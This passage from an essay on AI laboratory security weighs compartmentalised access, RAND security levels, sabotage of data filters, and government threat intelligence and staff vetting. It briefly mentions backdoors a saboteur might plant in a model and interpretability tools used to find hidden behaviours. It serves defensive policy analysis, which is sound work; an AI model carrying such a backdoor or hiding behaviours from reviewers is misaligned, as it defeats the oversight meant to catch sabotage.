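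The main drawback is slower research. People often solve a problem by reading another team's code, and they can't ask for access to work they don't know exists. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels do. A company that accepts these drawbacks when its competitors don't may fall behind them, which Nevo gives as a reason the market won't produce enough security.

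Compartments can also make models less safe. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, requires full access to the weights and so breaks its SL3 rules. Researchers use such tools to look for hidden behaviours, including backdoors that a saboteur might plant. If few employees know about a dangerous project, fewer people can also object to it or notice that its safety tests were careless.

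A laboratory can avoid part of this conflict by setting read and write access separately. To prevent sabotage, it should let very few people change the data filter. If the filter uses well-known techniques, most of the research staff can have read access, since each reader might notice a bad change. Only the people who use an unpublished training method should be able to read it, since wider access would make it easier to steal.

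Safety researchers need an exception to the limits on access between compartments, but one that doesn't let an attacker with a stolen login into all of them. They could study the weights in the isolated room RAND describes, where they can use any software but can't carry data out. A few safety reviewers could also be allowed to read across compartments, using separate devices that they don't use for email or browsing. These reviewers would be attractive targets, but there would be few enough of them to protect well. This seems better than giving the whole company access or leaving each team to judge the safety of its own work.

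### Government help with vetting and threat intelligence

Gekker and colleagues argue that laboratories face state threats that no company can handle alone. They propose that governments share classified intelligence about these threats, help to vet staff and pay for protections that companies can't justify commercially. The leaders they consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth among the field's priorities.

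The main proposals in this field share many authors. Nevo wrote his own essay and co-wrote both RAND's report and Gekker and colleagues' paper. Some of the people who wrote that paper work for Irregular, which sells security testing to laboratories and governments, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. Agreement between these publications is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

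The case for sharing threat intelligence is stronger. OpenAI learned of the SweetSpecter phishing campaign only because an outside source told it. An intelligence agency may see a state group preparing an attack long before the target could, and a short warning with technical details may be enough for the laboratory to find the intruder. Nevo also proposes faster security clearances for key industry staff, so that agencies can tell them more.

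Secrecy makes this information less useful. If only three people at a laboratory are allowed to read a warning, they may be unable to tell the engineers who have to act on it. Agencies can reduce the problem by removing details about sources and sharing only what defenders need, such as the internet addresses a group uses. Agencies also use some software flaws for their own spying and may not want to reveal them.

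Nevo would go further and have the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises. The agencies could use methods that private testers don't have, which would make the tests much more realistic. But they would also learn how to get into the laboratories. A company would have to trust them to use this knowledge only for defence, and its foreign customers might not share that trust.

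Vetting is harder to justify for most staff. A government can check records that an employer can't see, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. Nevo suggests adapting employment law where necessary and cites the rules for nuclear facilities as a precedent. Vetting could reveal a foreign intelligence connection or debts that leave someone open to bribery.

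However, vetting doesn't help against stolen logins, and it sometimes fails even where governments take it most seriously. RAND points out that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Government vetting could also exclude many researchers, since US security clearances are generally open only to citizens and laboratories hire from all over the world. Requiring clearances for AI staff might therefore deprive a laboratory of some of its best researchers and repeat the unfair suspicion of particular nationalities that earlier American investigations produced.

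It would be reasonable to offer threat warnings to every frontier laboratory now and to reserve government vetting for the few people with the most dangerous access. A laboratory that gives fewer people such access has less need for the vetting.
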